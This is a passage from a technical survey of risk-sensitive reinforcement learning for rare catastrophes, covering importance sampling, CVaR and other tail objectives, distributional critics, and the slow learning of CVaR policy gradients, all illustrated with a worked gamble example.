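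Importance sampling removes the distortion. The agent draws each outcome with a convenient probability q instead of its true probability p, then multiplies the result by the weight p/q. If the simulator produces the catastrophe on 10% of risky draws, its weight is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and the weight of the ordinary payoff is 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. A loss of 500 then counts as −5 and a payoff of 2 counts as 2.22, so the average is

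0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 2.22 = 1.498

The estimate is now correct and much less noisy. The agent needs about 29 risky draws for a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe, compared with about 3,000 at the natural rate. The table gives the standard error of the estimated mean for L = 500.

| Catastrophes as a share of risky draws | Weight on catastrophe | Weight on ordinary payoff | Standard error after 1,000 draws |
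|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (natural rate) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 9.99 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.00101 | 99.9 | 0.63 |

Oversampling can go too far. At 99% the estimate is noisier than under natural sampling, because the few ordinary payoffs carry huge weights.

The correction also reduces the swings in the estimate that caused the relapse at L = 2,000. With the catastrophe drawn at 10% and the same step size of 0.1, a weighted loss of −20 moves the estimate from 2 to 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, close to the true mean of −0.002. The full loss of −2,000 would move it to −198.2. Catastrophes also recur after ten risky draws on average, so the effect of each one on the estimate doesn't have to last long.

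But importance sampling leaves the objective alone, so a risk-neutral agent still gambles at L = 500.

### Choosing what to oversample

Frank, Mannor and Precup's *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008) brought this correction into reinforcement learning for events outside the agent's control, such as a gust of wind that overturns a robot. The method assumes a simulator in which the designer can change only the probability of the event. The gamble fits this setting if the catastrophe is a storm that comes with probability 0.001 whatever the agent does, but harms the agent only if it has taken the risky action.

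Their algorithm multiplies each learning target by the weight and adjusts the sampling rate as it learns. It tracks how much rare and ordinary events each contribute to a state's value at their true probabilities. It then takes the absolute values of these contributions and samples rare events in proportion to their share of the total. For the risky action at L = 500, rare events contribute 0.5 and ordinary ones 1.998, so the rate settles at 20%, the best rate in the table. At L = 2,000, the rate rises to 50%.

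Frank and colleagues first tested their algorithm on small random environments with an event probability of 0.001. It had a lower error than the ordinary learning method, even though the ordinary method was given 2,300 real steps for each step the algorithm took, enough for a 90% chance of seeing an event. In a second test, the algorithm estimated the value of a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities. It raised the daily chance of a link failure from 0.00896 to 0.155 and converged much faster. (The stated rate of one failure per link every 1,460 days would give a natural chance of about 0.006 for nine links, not 0.00896.) Both tests used a fixed policy, so they show that the algorithm speeds up evaluation, but not whether it helps an agent learn to act better.

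Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, addressed that question. Their method also drops the requirement that the designer know in advance which events matter. The designer supplies only a list of conditions that the simulator can vary, such as wind or friction. OFFER alternates between two updates. One improves the policy from weighted samples, and the other changes the simulated conditions to reduce the variance of the policy update. (The cross-entropy method, another way to shift sampling, can do a similar job for agents that maximize CVaR.)

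One test of OFFER used mountain car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted sideways and all penalties grew a thousandfold. Across 48 runs, ordinary policy-gradient learning improved on normal episodes but hardly improved overall. OFFER did much better overall. It learned to sample the rare episodes about 80% of the time when the agent could tell the two kinds apart, and about 90% when it could not. These rates make sense because the rare episodes would account for about 91% of the expected penalty if both kinds took equally long. On a simulated robot arm that was occasionally close to a wall, OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the baseline failed to solve the task.

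OFFER still has to sample a rare event before it can make that event more frequent. Its second update makes the conditions behind each sampled episode more likely, most strongly for episodes with large policy gradients. Until the first rare event is sampled, the update only reinforces the conditions behind normal episodes. At a rate of 1% this phase is short, but at one in a million it could last longer than the training budget allows unless the designer starts with a higher rate.

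*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies a rule like that of Frank and colleagues to learning a policy for a network operator, who moves users' computing jobs between nearby servers and can keep backups at extra cost. The tabular version of its weighted Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy, and the paper adds deep Q-learning and actor-critic versions for larger networks. In the single-user experiment, failures occurred at a rate of 1% and had a cost of 500, while ordinary delays had costs between 2 and 10. Averaged over 10 runs, the agent had lower costs during failures and overall, but somewhat higher costs in normal operation because of the backups. Without importance sampling, the agent learned to avoid the large losses in only some runs.

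The weights used by Siew and colleagues restore the true failure rate, so the agent minimizes average cost, although they call the learned policy risk-averse. The agent buys backups because an unprotected user loses about 5 per step on average, as much as from an ordinary delay. They chose a failure rate of 1% partly because failures at 0.1% would contribute less to the expected cost. At that lower rate, a risk-neutral agent could learn the exact failure rate and still decide that backups were not worth the money.

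### Restarting from risky states

An agent can also encounter danger more often if its training episodes start close to it. This doesn't change the probability of each outcome from any given state, so the value estimates need no reweighting. For example, a simulator that restarts a car just before a sharp bend produces more crashes, but the chance of crashing from that point stays the same.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a framework called RARE. The agent keeps an archive of states it has visited. It periodically stops learning and runs many simulations from each archived state to measure how well its policy does there. It then estimates the regret, which is the gap between that performance and the best performance seen so far from similar states. One version starts more episodes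 in states with high regret, and another gives transitions from those episodes more weight in replay. Without the regret estimate, an agent that focused on poor performance would waste time on states where no policy could do well, and this happened in a test.

On one map of Racetrack, a driving task on a grid, the trained agent reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.5 for DQN. Even the best agent missed the goal about a quarter of the time, so these failures were not rare. Gros and colleagues averaged only over agents that reached the goal at all, which overstates the performance of any method that often fails to train.

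Restarts help when the risk builds over several steps, but they would not help with the gamble, because every episode already starts at the dangerous choice and the catastrophe still occurs once in a thousand risky draws.

### Learned scenario selection in 2026

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned warning model with a correction for oversampling. The warning model is a small network trained to predict which situations will make a robot fail. It resembles the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, but the robot's trainers use it to seek out dangerous situations in training rather than avoid them. The method extends 2026 work by Feng and colleagues on self-driving cars.

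The selection rule mixes the risk scores with a small uniform probability, so every candidate situation has some chance of entering the data. The training procedure then resamples the collected data in proportion to p/q to approximate the original mix. A policy trained this way can get worse at routine tasks, so He and colleagues keep the original policy and use the risk score to choose which of the two acts. The combined systems cut failure rates by 59–67% in walking and object handling, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow language instructions. These reductions reflect the whole procedure, including the switch between policies, and not just better sampling.

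A small classification experiment in the same paper shows that concentrating on dangerous cases worsens performance on routine ones. Two training sets had the same size and the same proportion of critical examples, but the first covered ten kinds of critical case and one kind of routine case, while the second covered one kind of critical case and ten kinds of routine case. On critical cases absent from the second set, the classifier trained on the first scored 77.2% and the one trained on the second scored 45.4%. On routine cases, they scored 70.8% and 92.4% respectively. Reweighting cannot fix this because it changes only how often existing examples appear and doesn't add missing ones.

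### What the designer must know

All these methods need a person or a test to recognise a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear needs the least, only a label after the event, but it must have real or simulated catastrophes to label. The method of Frank and colleagues requires a list of the rare events. OFFER can work without the list because large penalties mark the events, so it would miss a disaster that the reward doesn't record.

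Control over the simulator is a stronger requirement. Importance sampling can raise the rate of storms only if the simulator already includes them.

Long episodes also make the weights vary widely, because the weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a storm that the simulator raises to 10%. An episode without storms then has a weight of about 34,000, and one with ten storms, the average number, has a weight near 10⁻¹⁶. Almost every simulated episode contributes almost nothing to the estimate, which depends mainly on a few calm ones. Frank and colleagues and FIRE avoid much of this problem by correcting one-step targets, and the mountain car experiment avoids it by sampling only once per episode whether the rare event occurs.

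The true probability of a catastrophe is the hardest thing to know. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that in practice designers know neither the real distribution of states nor the exact one in the simulator. Frank and colleagues considered learning event rates from data but expected it to be difficult, and the gamble shows why. If the true probability is 0.002 instead of 0.001, the mean of the risky action at L = 500 drops from 1.498 to 0.996, and the safe action becomes the better one even for a risk-neutral agent. An agent trained with weights based on 0.001 would still choose the risky action. More simulated draws would only make its estimate of 1.498 more precise, and detecting the error would take thousands of risky draws in the real world.

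## Objectives that weigh the worst returns

To make an agent refuse the gamble at L = 500, the designer has to change what the agent maximizes. Researchers have proposed many replacements for the mean return, and they differ greatly in how much weight they give a huge, rare loss.

### Four objectives and one rare loss

The worst-case objective scores an action by its lowest possible return:

J = min R

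This score does not depend on probability, so an agent that uses it refuses the gamble at L = 500 whether the catastrophe happens once in a thousand draws or once in a trillion. It would refuse even at L = 0, since 0 is less than the safe payoff of 1. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2023) criticizes worst-case methods for giving up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one.

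Another objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

J = E[R] − λ Var[R]

Because the loss is squared in the variance, even a small λ makes the agent refuse the gamble. At L = 500, the variance is about 252, and any λ above 0.002 is enough. But variance also penalizes unusually high returns. For example, an action that pays 1 with probability 0.999 and 501 otherwise is never worse than the safe action, yet at λ = 0.01 it scores about −1 and the agent rejects it. Rigter calls such behaviour irrational and recommends "coherent" risk measures, which rule it out because they never give a worse score to an action with better returns in every outcome.

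The exponential or entropic utility appeared in early work on risk in sequential decisions:

J = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)]

As θ approaches zero, the score approaches the mean return, and as θ grows, it approaches the worst case. The exponential magnifies large losses, so the catastrophe dominates the gamble's score once θL exceeds about 7. Beyond that point the score is roughly −L + 6.9/θ, which counts the full loss minus a fixed allowance for its rarity. The result also depends on the units of reward. At θ = 0.001 and L = 500 the agent gambles, but it refuses if the designer multiplies every reward by ten without changing θ.

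CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of returns, has an equivalent form that turns it into an optimization problem. Muni and colleagues credit it to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

CVaR(α) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − R, 0)] }

Here c is a trial cutoff. The expression subtracts the average shortfall below c, multiplied by 1/α, from c itself. For the gamble at L = 500 and α = 1%, a cutoff of 2 gives 2 − 100 × 0.001 × 502 = −48.2, the value found earlier by averaging the tail. Cutoffs of 1 and 3 give −49.1 and −147.2. The expression is highest when c is the α-quantile of the returns. For any fixed c, it contains only an ordinary average, which is useful in longer tasks.

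The table compares the objectives on three versions of the gamble. The safe action scores 1 under all of them.

| Objective | L = 500, one in 1,000 | L = 2,000, one in 1,000 | L = 500, one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | −500 | −2,000 | −500 |
| Mean − 0.01 × variance | −1.02 | −40.0 | 1.997 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | −12.0 | −1,309 | 1.985 |
| CVaR, α = 25% | −0.008 | −6.01 | 1.998 |
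| CVaR, α = 1% | −48.2 | −198.2 | 1.95 |

Making the loss four times larger multiplies the CVaR penalty by 4 and the variance penalty by 16, and lowers the entropic score from −12 to −1,309. When the catastrophe becomes a thousand times rarer, the agent takes the gamble under every objective except the worst case.

### Matching alpha to the probability

A catastrophe of probability p below α gets a weight of p/α in CVaR. In the running example, α = 25% gives it a weight of 0.4%, and α = 1% gives it 10%. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses an equivalent definition that makes the limit explicit. CVaR is the lowest mean that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. CVaR can therefore also be read as a game against an adversary. An outcome with zero probability keeps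 zero weight, however small α is.

The weight determines how large a loss the agent tolerates. It refuses the gamble when L exceeds α/p − 2. With p = 0.001, that threshold is 998 for a risk-neutral agent, 248 at α = 25%, and 8 at α = 1%. If the catastrophe's probability is one in a million, an agent with α = 1% accepts any loss up to 9,998. The caution that a given α produces therefore depends on the catastrophe's probability, and a designer who wants protection against a particular disaster needs at least a rough idea of its probability and size. Setting α below p avoids the problem by giving the catastrophe full weight, but the objective then ignores everything else the action might return.

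### Critics that learn the whole distribution

To maximize CVaR the agent needs to know more about its returns than their mean. Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the single number Q(s, a) with an estimate of the random return Z(s, a). Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation behind these methods:

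Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

The equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. After a transition, the critic (the network that estimates returns) takes its predicted distribution for the next state and action, multiplies every possible return by γ, and adds the observed reward. It then moves its prediction for the current state and action towards the result. The main methods differ in how they represent the distribution.

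C51 uses a fixed row of evenly spaced returns, 51 in the standard version, and the network outputs a probability for each. The shrinking and shifting usually moves the possible returns off these fixed points, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest points. The designer must choose the range in advance. With a range of −10 to 10, C51 would record a loss of 500 as a loss of 10. The gamble's CVaR at α = 10% would then be 1.88 instead of −3.02, and the agent would gamble. A range of −500 to 500 includes the loss but puts the points 20 apart. Any certain payoff between 0 and 18 would then have a CVaR of 0 at α = 10%.

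QR-DQN, introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. The network outputs N returns, each with probability 1/N, and each estimates the quantile at the middle of its slice of probability. Training uses an asymmetric loss, so for the quantile at level τ, a target above the estimate pushes it up with strength τ and a target below pushes it down with strength 1 − τ. The estimate settles where a fraction τ of the targets lies below it.

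This removes the need for a range, but N limits how rare an event the critic can represent. With 200 quantiles, the lowest one sits at the 0.25% level. The gamble's quantile at that level is 2, so all 200 estimates converge to 2 and the catastrophe vanishes from the learned distribution, even if the data contain it at the right rate. The agent then gambles at any L and any α. It takes more than 500 quantiles to give the catastrophe a place. (QR-DQN smooths the loss for small errors, which lowers the bottom quantiles a little, but a loss of 500 still pulls on them no harder than a loss of 5.)

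The implicit quantile network (IQN) takes τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that quantile, so it has no fixed number of slices. Training applies the same asymmetric loss at random values of τ between 0 and 1. To choose an action, the agent averages the network's outputs over random values of τ for each action and picks the action with the highest average. It draws τ between 0 and 1 to rank actions by mean return, or between 0 and α to rank them by CVaR.

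That rule can miss rare catastrophes because it relies on a sample of τ values. Dabney and colleagues used 32 per decision. In the gamble, only values below 0.001 correspond to the catastrophe. The chance that all 32 miss it is 3% at α = 1% and 88% at α = 25%. So even with a perfect critic, an agent with α = 25% would usually see only payoffs of 2 and gamble, although the gamble's true CVaR is below 1.

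On 57 Atari games, agents that acted on the mean of a learned distribution already did better than DQN, with median scores of 178% of human performance for C51, 193% for QR-DQN, and 218% for IQN, against 79% for DQN. Dabney and colleagues tested risk-averse action selection on six games. CVaR at α = 10% raised the average score substantially in Asterix and Assault but lowered it somewhat in Q*bert and Space Invaders. They suggest that risk aversion may work as a heuristic for staying alive, which often earns points. They measured average scores rather than the tail, so the experiment did not test whether risk aversion protects against rare disasters.

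These critics model aleatoric uncertainty only, so a catastrophe missing from the data is missing from the learned distribution too.

### Worst Cases Policy Gradients

Choosing the action with the highest CVaR is easy when there are only a few actions to compare. For continuous actions such as acceleration, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a second network, the actor, to output the action directly. The critic predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the return and treats the distribution as normal. CVaR then has a closed form:

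CVaR(α) = μ − σ φ(z)/α

Here z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The critic calculates how CVaR would change if the action changed slightly, and the actor moves its output in the direction that raises CVaR. Both networks receive α as an input. A new α is drawn at the start of each episode and kept fixed throughout, so one actor learns a range of behaviours, and the user can choose among them after training.

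The formula printed in the paper has φ(α)/Φ(α) in place of φ(z)/α, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At α = 0.01, the printed version gives the CVaR for a risk level of about 50%, and at α = 1 it gives the CVaR for 84%. If the code matches the printed formula, α in the experiments controlled how cautious the agent was but did not equal the fraction of outcomes it averaged.

A normal distribution also fits rare catastrophes badly. For the gamble at L = 500, it gives a CVaR of −40.8 at α = 1%, fairly close to the true value of −48.2. But it overstates the loss at α = 25%, giving −18.7 instead of −0.008, and understates it at α = 0.1%, giving −51.9 instead of −500. Tang and colleagues proposed heavy-tailed or mixture distributions for future work.

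Tang and colleagues simulated a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. The agent controlled only its acceleration, and every other car randomly yielded, ignored the agent or sped up. A collision carried a penalty of 50, a completed manoeuvre earned a reward between 10 and 60 depending on speed, and an uncompleted one earned nothing. After training, they made the traffic faster or denser and ran 100 trials in each condition.

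| Agent in altered traffic | Left turn: collisions | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst Cases Policy Gradients, α = 0.02 | 0% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| Worst Cases Policy Gradients, α = 0.1 | 0% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| Worst Cases Policy Gradients, α = 1 | 15–26% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| C51 | 4–14% | 5–9% | 91–95% |
| D4PG | 1–5% | 8–14% | 86–92% |

The method worked better on the left turn, where the two cautious settings completed every turn without a collision. In the merge, they avoided collisions mostly by not merging. A middle setting of 0.6 did better, merging successfully in 70–94% of trials and colliding in at most 2%. But DDPG, the mean-maximizing algorithm that the method builds on, merged successfully in 95–99% of trials and collided in 1–5%.

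Comparing low α with α = 1 can exaggerate the benefit of risk aversion, because some other agents that maximize the mean did better than the α = 1 agent. PPO mostly collided more often than that agent, but C51 collided less often in both tasks. D4PG, which learns a distribution of returns but acts on the average, is a stronger baseline in the left turn, where it collided in 1–5% of trials. Collisions were also common in these tests, so the tests provide little evidence about one-in-a-thousand disasters.

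Tang and colleagues then moved the trained actor, without further training, to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. The collision rate rose from 0% at α = 0.2 to 42% at α = 1 in the left turn, and from 2% to 24% in the merge. They had first tried the simpler remedy of raising the collision penalty from 50 to as much as 1,000, but the resulting agents were so cautious that they often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

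### Why CVaR does not split into steps

A two-step example shows why an agent cannot maximize the CVaR of the whole return one step at a time. Suppose that an episode begins with a loss of 10 with probability 25%, and with no loss otherwise. The agent then chooses between the safe action and the gamble at L = 500. With α = 25% and no discounting, it has four possible plans:

| After the loss | After no loss | CVaR of the total return |
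|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −9 |
| Risky | Safe | −8.50 |
| Safe | Risky | −10.47 |
| Risky | Risky | −9.98 |

Under the best plan, the agent gambles after the loss and plays safe otherwise. Episodes that begin with the loss make up exactly the worst quarter of outcomes, so only their mean matters, and gambling gives the higher mean. Episodes without the loss stay out of the worst quarter as long as the agent plays safe.

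The choice at the second step is the same in both cases, yet the best action depends on what happened before. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot follow this plan. The agent may also abandon the plan midway. If it recalculates after the loss, using only the return still to come, the gamble has a CVaR of −0.008 and the safe action 1, so it plays safe. The literature calls this time inconsistency. (At α = 1%, the best plan is to play safe in both cases.)

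CVaR of the total return is a static risk measure. Iterated CVaR, also called nested or dynamic CVaR, applies CVaR at the last step, uses the result as the value of that state, and then applies CVaR again at the step before. In the example, it values the second choice at 1 and the whole episode at −10 + 1 = −9, and the agent always plays safe. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that dynamic measures are time-consistent and have Bellman equations (the step-by-step recursions behind Q-learning), while static measures are often easier to interpret.

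Iterated CVaR can also be far more cautious than its α suggests. Rigter gives an example with two random steps, each equally likely to go well or badly, and four equally likely final costs. The worst two costs are 2 and 4, so static CVaR at α = 50% is their average, 3. Iterated CVaR counts only the bad half at each step, so it equals 4. Over ten such steps, it would depend only on the path where all ten go badly, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

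Agents that pick actions by the CVaR of a learned distribution, as IQN does, need not be optimal for either static or iterated CVaR, according to a 2022 proof by Lim and Malik that Muni and colleagues cite. Worst Cases Policy Gradients cannot follow the best plan in the example either, because its actor takes the state and a fixed α as input but not the rewards already received.

Instead of using the total return, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, minimize the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has reached a steady state. This objective does not distinguish isolated bad steps from clusters of them.

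### Adding memory to the state

The optimization form of CVaR suggests a way to solve the static problem exactly. For a fixed cutoff c, the agent minimizes the expected amount by which its return falls below c, which requires tracking the rewards it has accumulated so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding this running total to the state makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process. The designer solves it for every cutoff and keeps the policy with the best CVaR.

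In the two-step example, the best cutoff is −8. After losing 10, the agent is 2 below the cutoff. The safe action always leaves a shortfall of 1, while the gamble leaves a shortfall of 502 with probability 0.001, or 0.502 on average, so the agent gambles. Without the loss, the agent is 8 above the cutoff. The safe action then leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an average shortfall of 0.492, so the agent takes the safe action.

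This version gives the agent no reward until the end of the episode, when it receives minus its final shortfall. In February 2026, Muni and colleagues proposed rewarding each step by the amount it reduces the shortfall. In the example, the first loss gives a reward of −2. A safe action then gives +1, an ordinary risky payoff +2, and a catastrophe −500. The rewards in each sequence still add up to minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is unchanged, but the agent gets feedback as soon as its shortfall changes.

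The fix also ensures that the update converges to the correct values among all bounded functions. The older update does so only within a restricted class of functions, and a neural network would not automatically stay within that class. The older update's only bounded solution is zero everywhere.

Muni and colleagues approximate the running total with a grid of values. Their Q-learning version updates every grid value after each transition, because the observed reward determines how any running total would have changed. A single training run therefore covers all risk levels. The bound on the approximation error is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α, so severe risk aversion (a small α) requires a finer grid.

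The experiments used a small grid map with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. As α fell, the agent switched to a longer route and entered fewer craters. The method has a strong theoretical basis, but the experiments stored values in tables and penalized a crater only as much as ten steps, so they do not show how the method would work with deep networks or with a loss of 500.

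A rival approach adds the current risk level to the state instead of the running total. In the example, the level rises from 25% to 100% after the loss, which makes the agent risk-neutral, and falls to 0% otherwise. The approach seemed more practical because risk levels stay between 0% and 100%. But in 2023, Hau and colleagues found a case where it returns the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand explain that the step-by-step calculation can overestimate a policy's true CVaR. They also construct a task where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, whatever algorithm produces it.

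*Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends the running-total method from CVaR to spectral risk measures, which can average the CVaR at several levels. It optimizes them by combining the method with distributional critics.

### What caution costs on average

The obvious objection to all these objectives is that they sacrifice average return, as they do in the gamble at L = 500. An agent that refuses the gamble loses 0.498 in average reward per choice and avoids one catastrophe per thousand choices, which amounts to giving up 498 for each catastrophe avoided. Refusing is worthwhile only if the true harm of a catastrophe exceeds 998, the loss at which the two actions tie. A designer who believes that 500 already measures the full harm has no reason to refuse. Caution can go much further than this, as it did with the merging cars that never merged.

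Experiments with milder objectives suggest that the sacrifice is not inevitable. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, ranked the 30 episodes in each training batch by total reward and gave the poor ones more weight in the policy update. Their weighting function is

w(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + h)

where w(p) is the total weight on the worst fraction p of episodes. At h = 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe gets a weight of about 0.48%, similar to CVaR at α = 21%. Unlike CVaR, the function still gives some weight to the best episodes.

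Markowitz and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push objects among obstacles. They used two robots on three tasks, making six environments, with five random seeds each, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for every adverse event. At h = 0.5, the pessimistic agents earned more total reward and caused fewer adverse events than PPO and TRPO, two standard risk-neutral methods, in five of the six environments. In the sixth, they did so at a milder h = 0.25. In a second set of tests, pessimistic agents earned more than the risk-neutral baselines under the same limit on adverse events.

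No risk-averse agent could beat a perfectly optimized risk-neutral one on average reward. The pessimistic agents earned more because training is imperfect, and concentrating on bad episodes corrected weaknesses in the training. They also kept more randomness in their actions, which may have stopped them from settling too early on a poor policy. But randomness cannot be the whole explanation, because agents trained with another method, FOCOPS, acted even more randomly and performed worse. Some of the advantage over PPO may also come from a different rule for limiting update size, but pessimistic weighting also beat equal weighting within the same algorithm.

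This answers the objection for tasks where mishaps are frequent enough for the agent to learn from them. It does not apply to the gamble, where only 3% of batches of 30 risky draws contain a catastrophe, so an agent trained on a tail-focused objective has very little to learn from.

Where a real trade-off remains, the designer can limit it. Rigter shows that several policies can achieve the same best CVaR and gives a method for choosing the one with the highest mean when the environment is fully known. The designer can also maximize a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. With L = 500, a weight of just over 1% on CVaR at α = 1% is enough to make the agent refuse the gamble.

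## Why tail objectives learn slowly

The usual way to train an agent on CVaR throws away most of the episodes it collects. Ordinary policy-gradient learning runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy network so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely. The CVaR policy gradient keeps only the worst fraction α of the batch. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to 2015 work by Tamar and colleagues and write it as:

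gradient ≈ (1/(αN)) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(τᵢ), summing over the episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q

Here N is the number of episodes in the batch, Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the α-quantile of the batch's returns. The last factor is the direction to move the network's weights to make the actions of episode i more likely. With N = 400 and α = 5%, only the worst 20 episodes contribute to the update. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive for these episodes, the update can only make their actions less likely, and it never reinforces an action for leading to a good result.

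### The gamble under a CVaR gradient

At L = 500 and α = 5%, the safe action has a CVaR of 1 and the gamble has a CVaR of −8.04. If the agent always gambles, 67% of its batches of 400 contain no catastrophe. In those batches, every return is 2, so every weight Rᵢ − q is zero and the policy does not change.

An agent that picks each action half the time does little better. Each batch contains about 200 risky draws, and 82% of batches contain no catastrophe. In those batches, the worst 20 returns are all safe payoffs of 1, so the gradient is again zero. The agent learns only from the other 18% of batches, where each catastrophe has a weight of −501.

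Larger batches would make the gradient estimate less noisy, but even the exact gradient can point in the wrong direction. The table gives the CVaR of policies that mix the two actions.

| Share of risky choices | 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 5% | 1 | −4.01 | −8.02 | −8.52 | −8.24 | −8.04 |

An agent that gambles on more than about 95% of its choices can raise its CVaR by gambling even more. All its safe payoffs then fall within the worst 5% of outcomes, so replacing a safe payoff of 1 with a gamble worth 1.498 on average raises the average of that 5%. Small changes that each increase CVaR therefore lead to a policy that always gambles, although a policy that always chooses the safe option would have a far higher CVaR.

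### Blindness to success

The gradient can also vanish when the agent often succeeds. Suppose a quarter of episodes end with the same return, the lowest possible. In a batch of 400, the worst 20 episodes will then almost certainly be tied, so their weights are zero. The update doesn't use the roughly 300 better episodes. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

They prove how hard it is to escape. Let β be the share of outcomes tied at the lowest return, with β larger than α. The probability that the agent escapes within n updates is at most

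n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

The agent can escape the zero gradient only if it draws a batch in which no more than about 5% of episodes have the lowest return, although 25% are expected to. After any other batch the policy does not change, so the next batch has the same odds. For β = 25%, α = 5% and batches of N = 400 episodes, the probability of escaping within a million updates is at most about 10⁻⁸. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because the share of episodes with the lowest return then stays closer to 25%.

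Ties are common when rewards are discrete, for example when every episode that runs out of time gets the same score. Earlier analyses of the CVaR gradient often excluded ties by assuming continuous rewards. The theorem assumes plain gradient steps. Many optimizers also carry over momentum from earlier updates, but in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments this was not enough to restart learning.

### The Guarded Maze

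Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. If the agent crosses when the guard is there, it loses a number of points drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32.

The average charge on the short route is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4, which is less than the penalty for the extra steps on the long route, so the short route is best on average. But in 5% of episodes the charge exceeds 32 × ln 4, or about 44. An exponential charge that passes any given level exceeds it by 32 on average, so the mean charge in the worst 5% of episodes is about 76, which makes the long route best for CVaR at 5%.

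Greenberg and colleagues trained each agent for 250 updates with 400 episodes per update. At first, about 70% of episodes took the short route and 10% the long one. With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long routes rose to as much as 50%. But none of those successful episodes was among the worst 20. Learning stopped after about ten updates, when the worst 20 episodes in most batches all had a return of −32 because the agent had reached neither the guard nor the target.

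| Agent in the Guarded Maze | Mean return | CVaR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| QR-DQN, acting on the mean | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR at test time only | −32 | −39 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and testing | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR (the method of Greenberg and colleagues) | 2 | −7 |

The distributional agents had the same problem. QR-DQN learns from all returns, but when it chooses actions by CVaR, its choices still depend only on the lowest ones.

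### Soft risk and a sampler of hard conditions

CeSoR combines two remedies. The first, soft risk, starts with a risk-neutral objective and gradually lowers the risk level. At update m of M, the agent learns from the worst fraction

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m/(0.8M))

In the maze, α′ falls from 100% to 5% over the first 200 updates and then stays at 5%. Halfway through this decline, the agent learns from the worst 210 episodes of each batch, so it still learns from successful episodes.

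The second remedy makes hard conditions more frequent. The designer lets a sampler control some settings of the simulator, here the probability of a guard and the mean charge. After each batch, the sampler refits these settings to the conditions in the episodes with the lowest returns. This is the cross-entropy method, and importance sampling weights correct for the changed frequencies. One fifth of every batch still comes from the original settings, so the agent keeps encountering ordinary conditions. If the sampler could reproduce the worst 5% exactly, the variance of the gradient would fall to a twentieth or less.

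Neither remedy worked alone in the maze. The agent still failed to learn the long route with only the sampler, and it learned the short route with only soft risk. Because the two routes differ by only about 2 points in mean return, the long route should become better once α′ falls below roughly three quarters, after about 50 updates. But Greenberg and colleagues report that by the time the agent learned to avoid the guard again, it no longer tried the long route.

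"Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning" credits CeSoR's sampler with keeping the agent cautious during the risk-neutral phase. Exact importance weights would cancel that effect on average, so the sampler would reduce noise without adding caution. However, CeSoR's code limits the weights to between 1/5 and 5. If the sampler raised the gamble's catastrophe rate from 0.1% to 10%, the correct weight would be 0.01, but the code would use 0.2. Even with some episodes drawn at the original rate, catastrophes would count about 16 times as much as they should. A risk-neutral agent would then refuse the gamble at L = 500, so some of CeSoR's caution may come from the limit on the weights.

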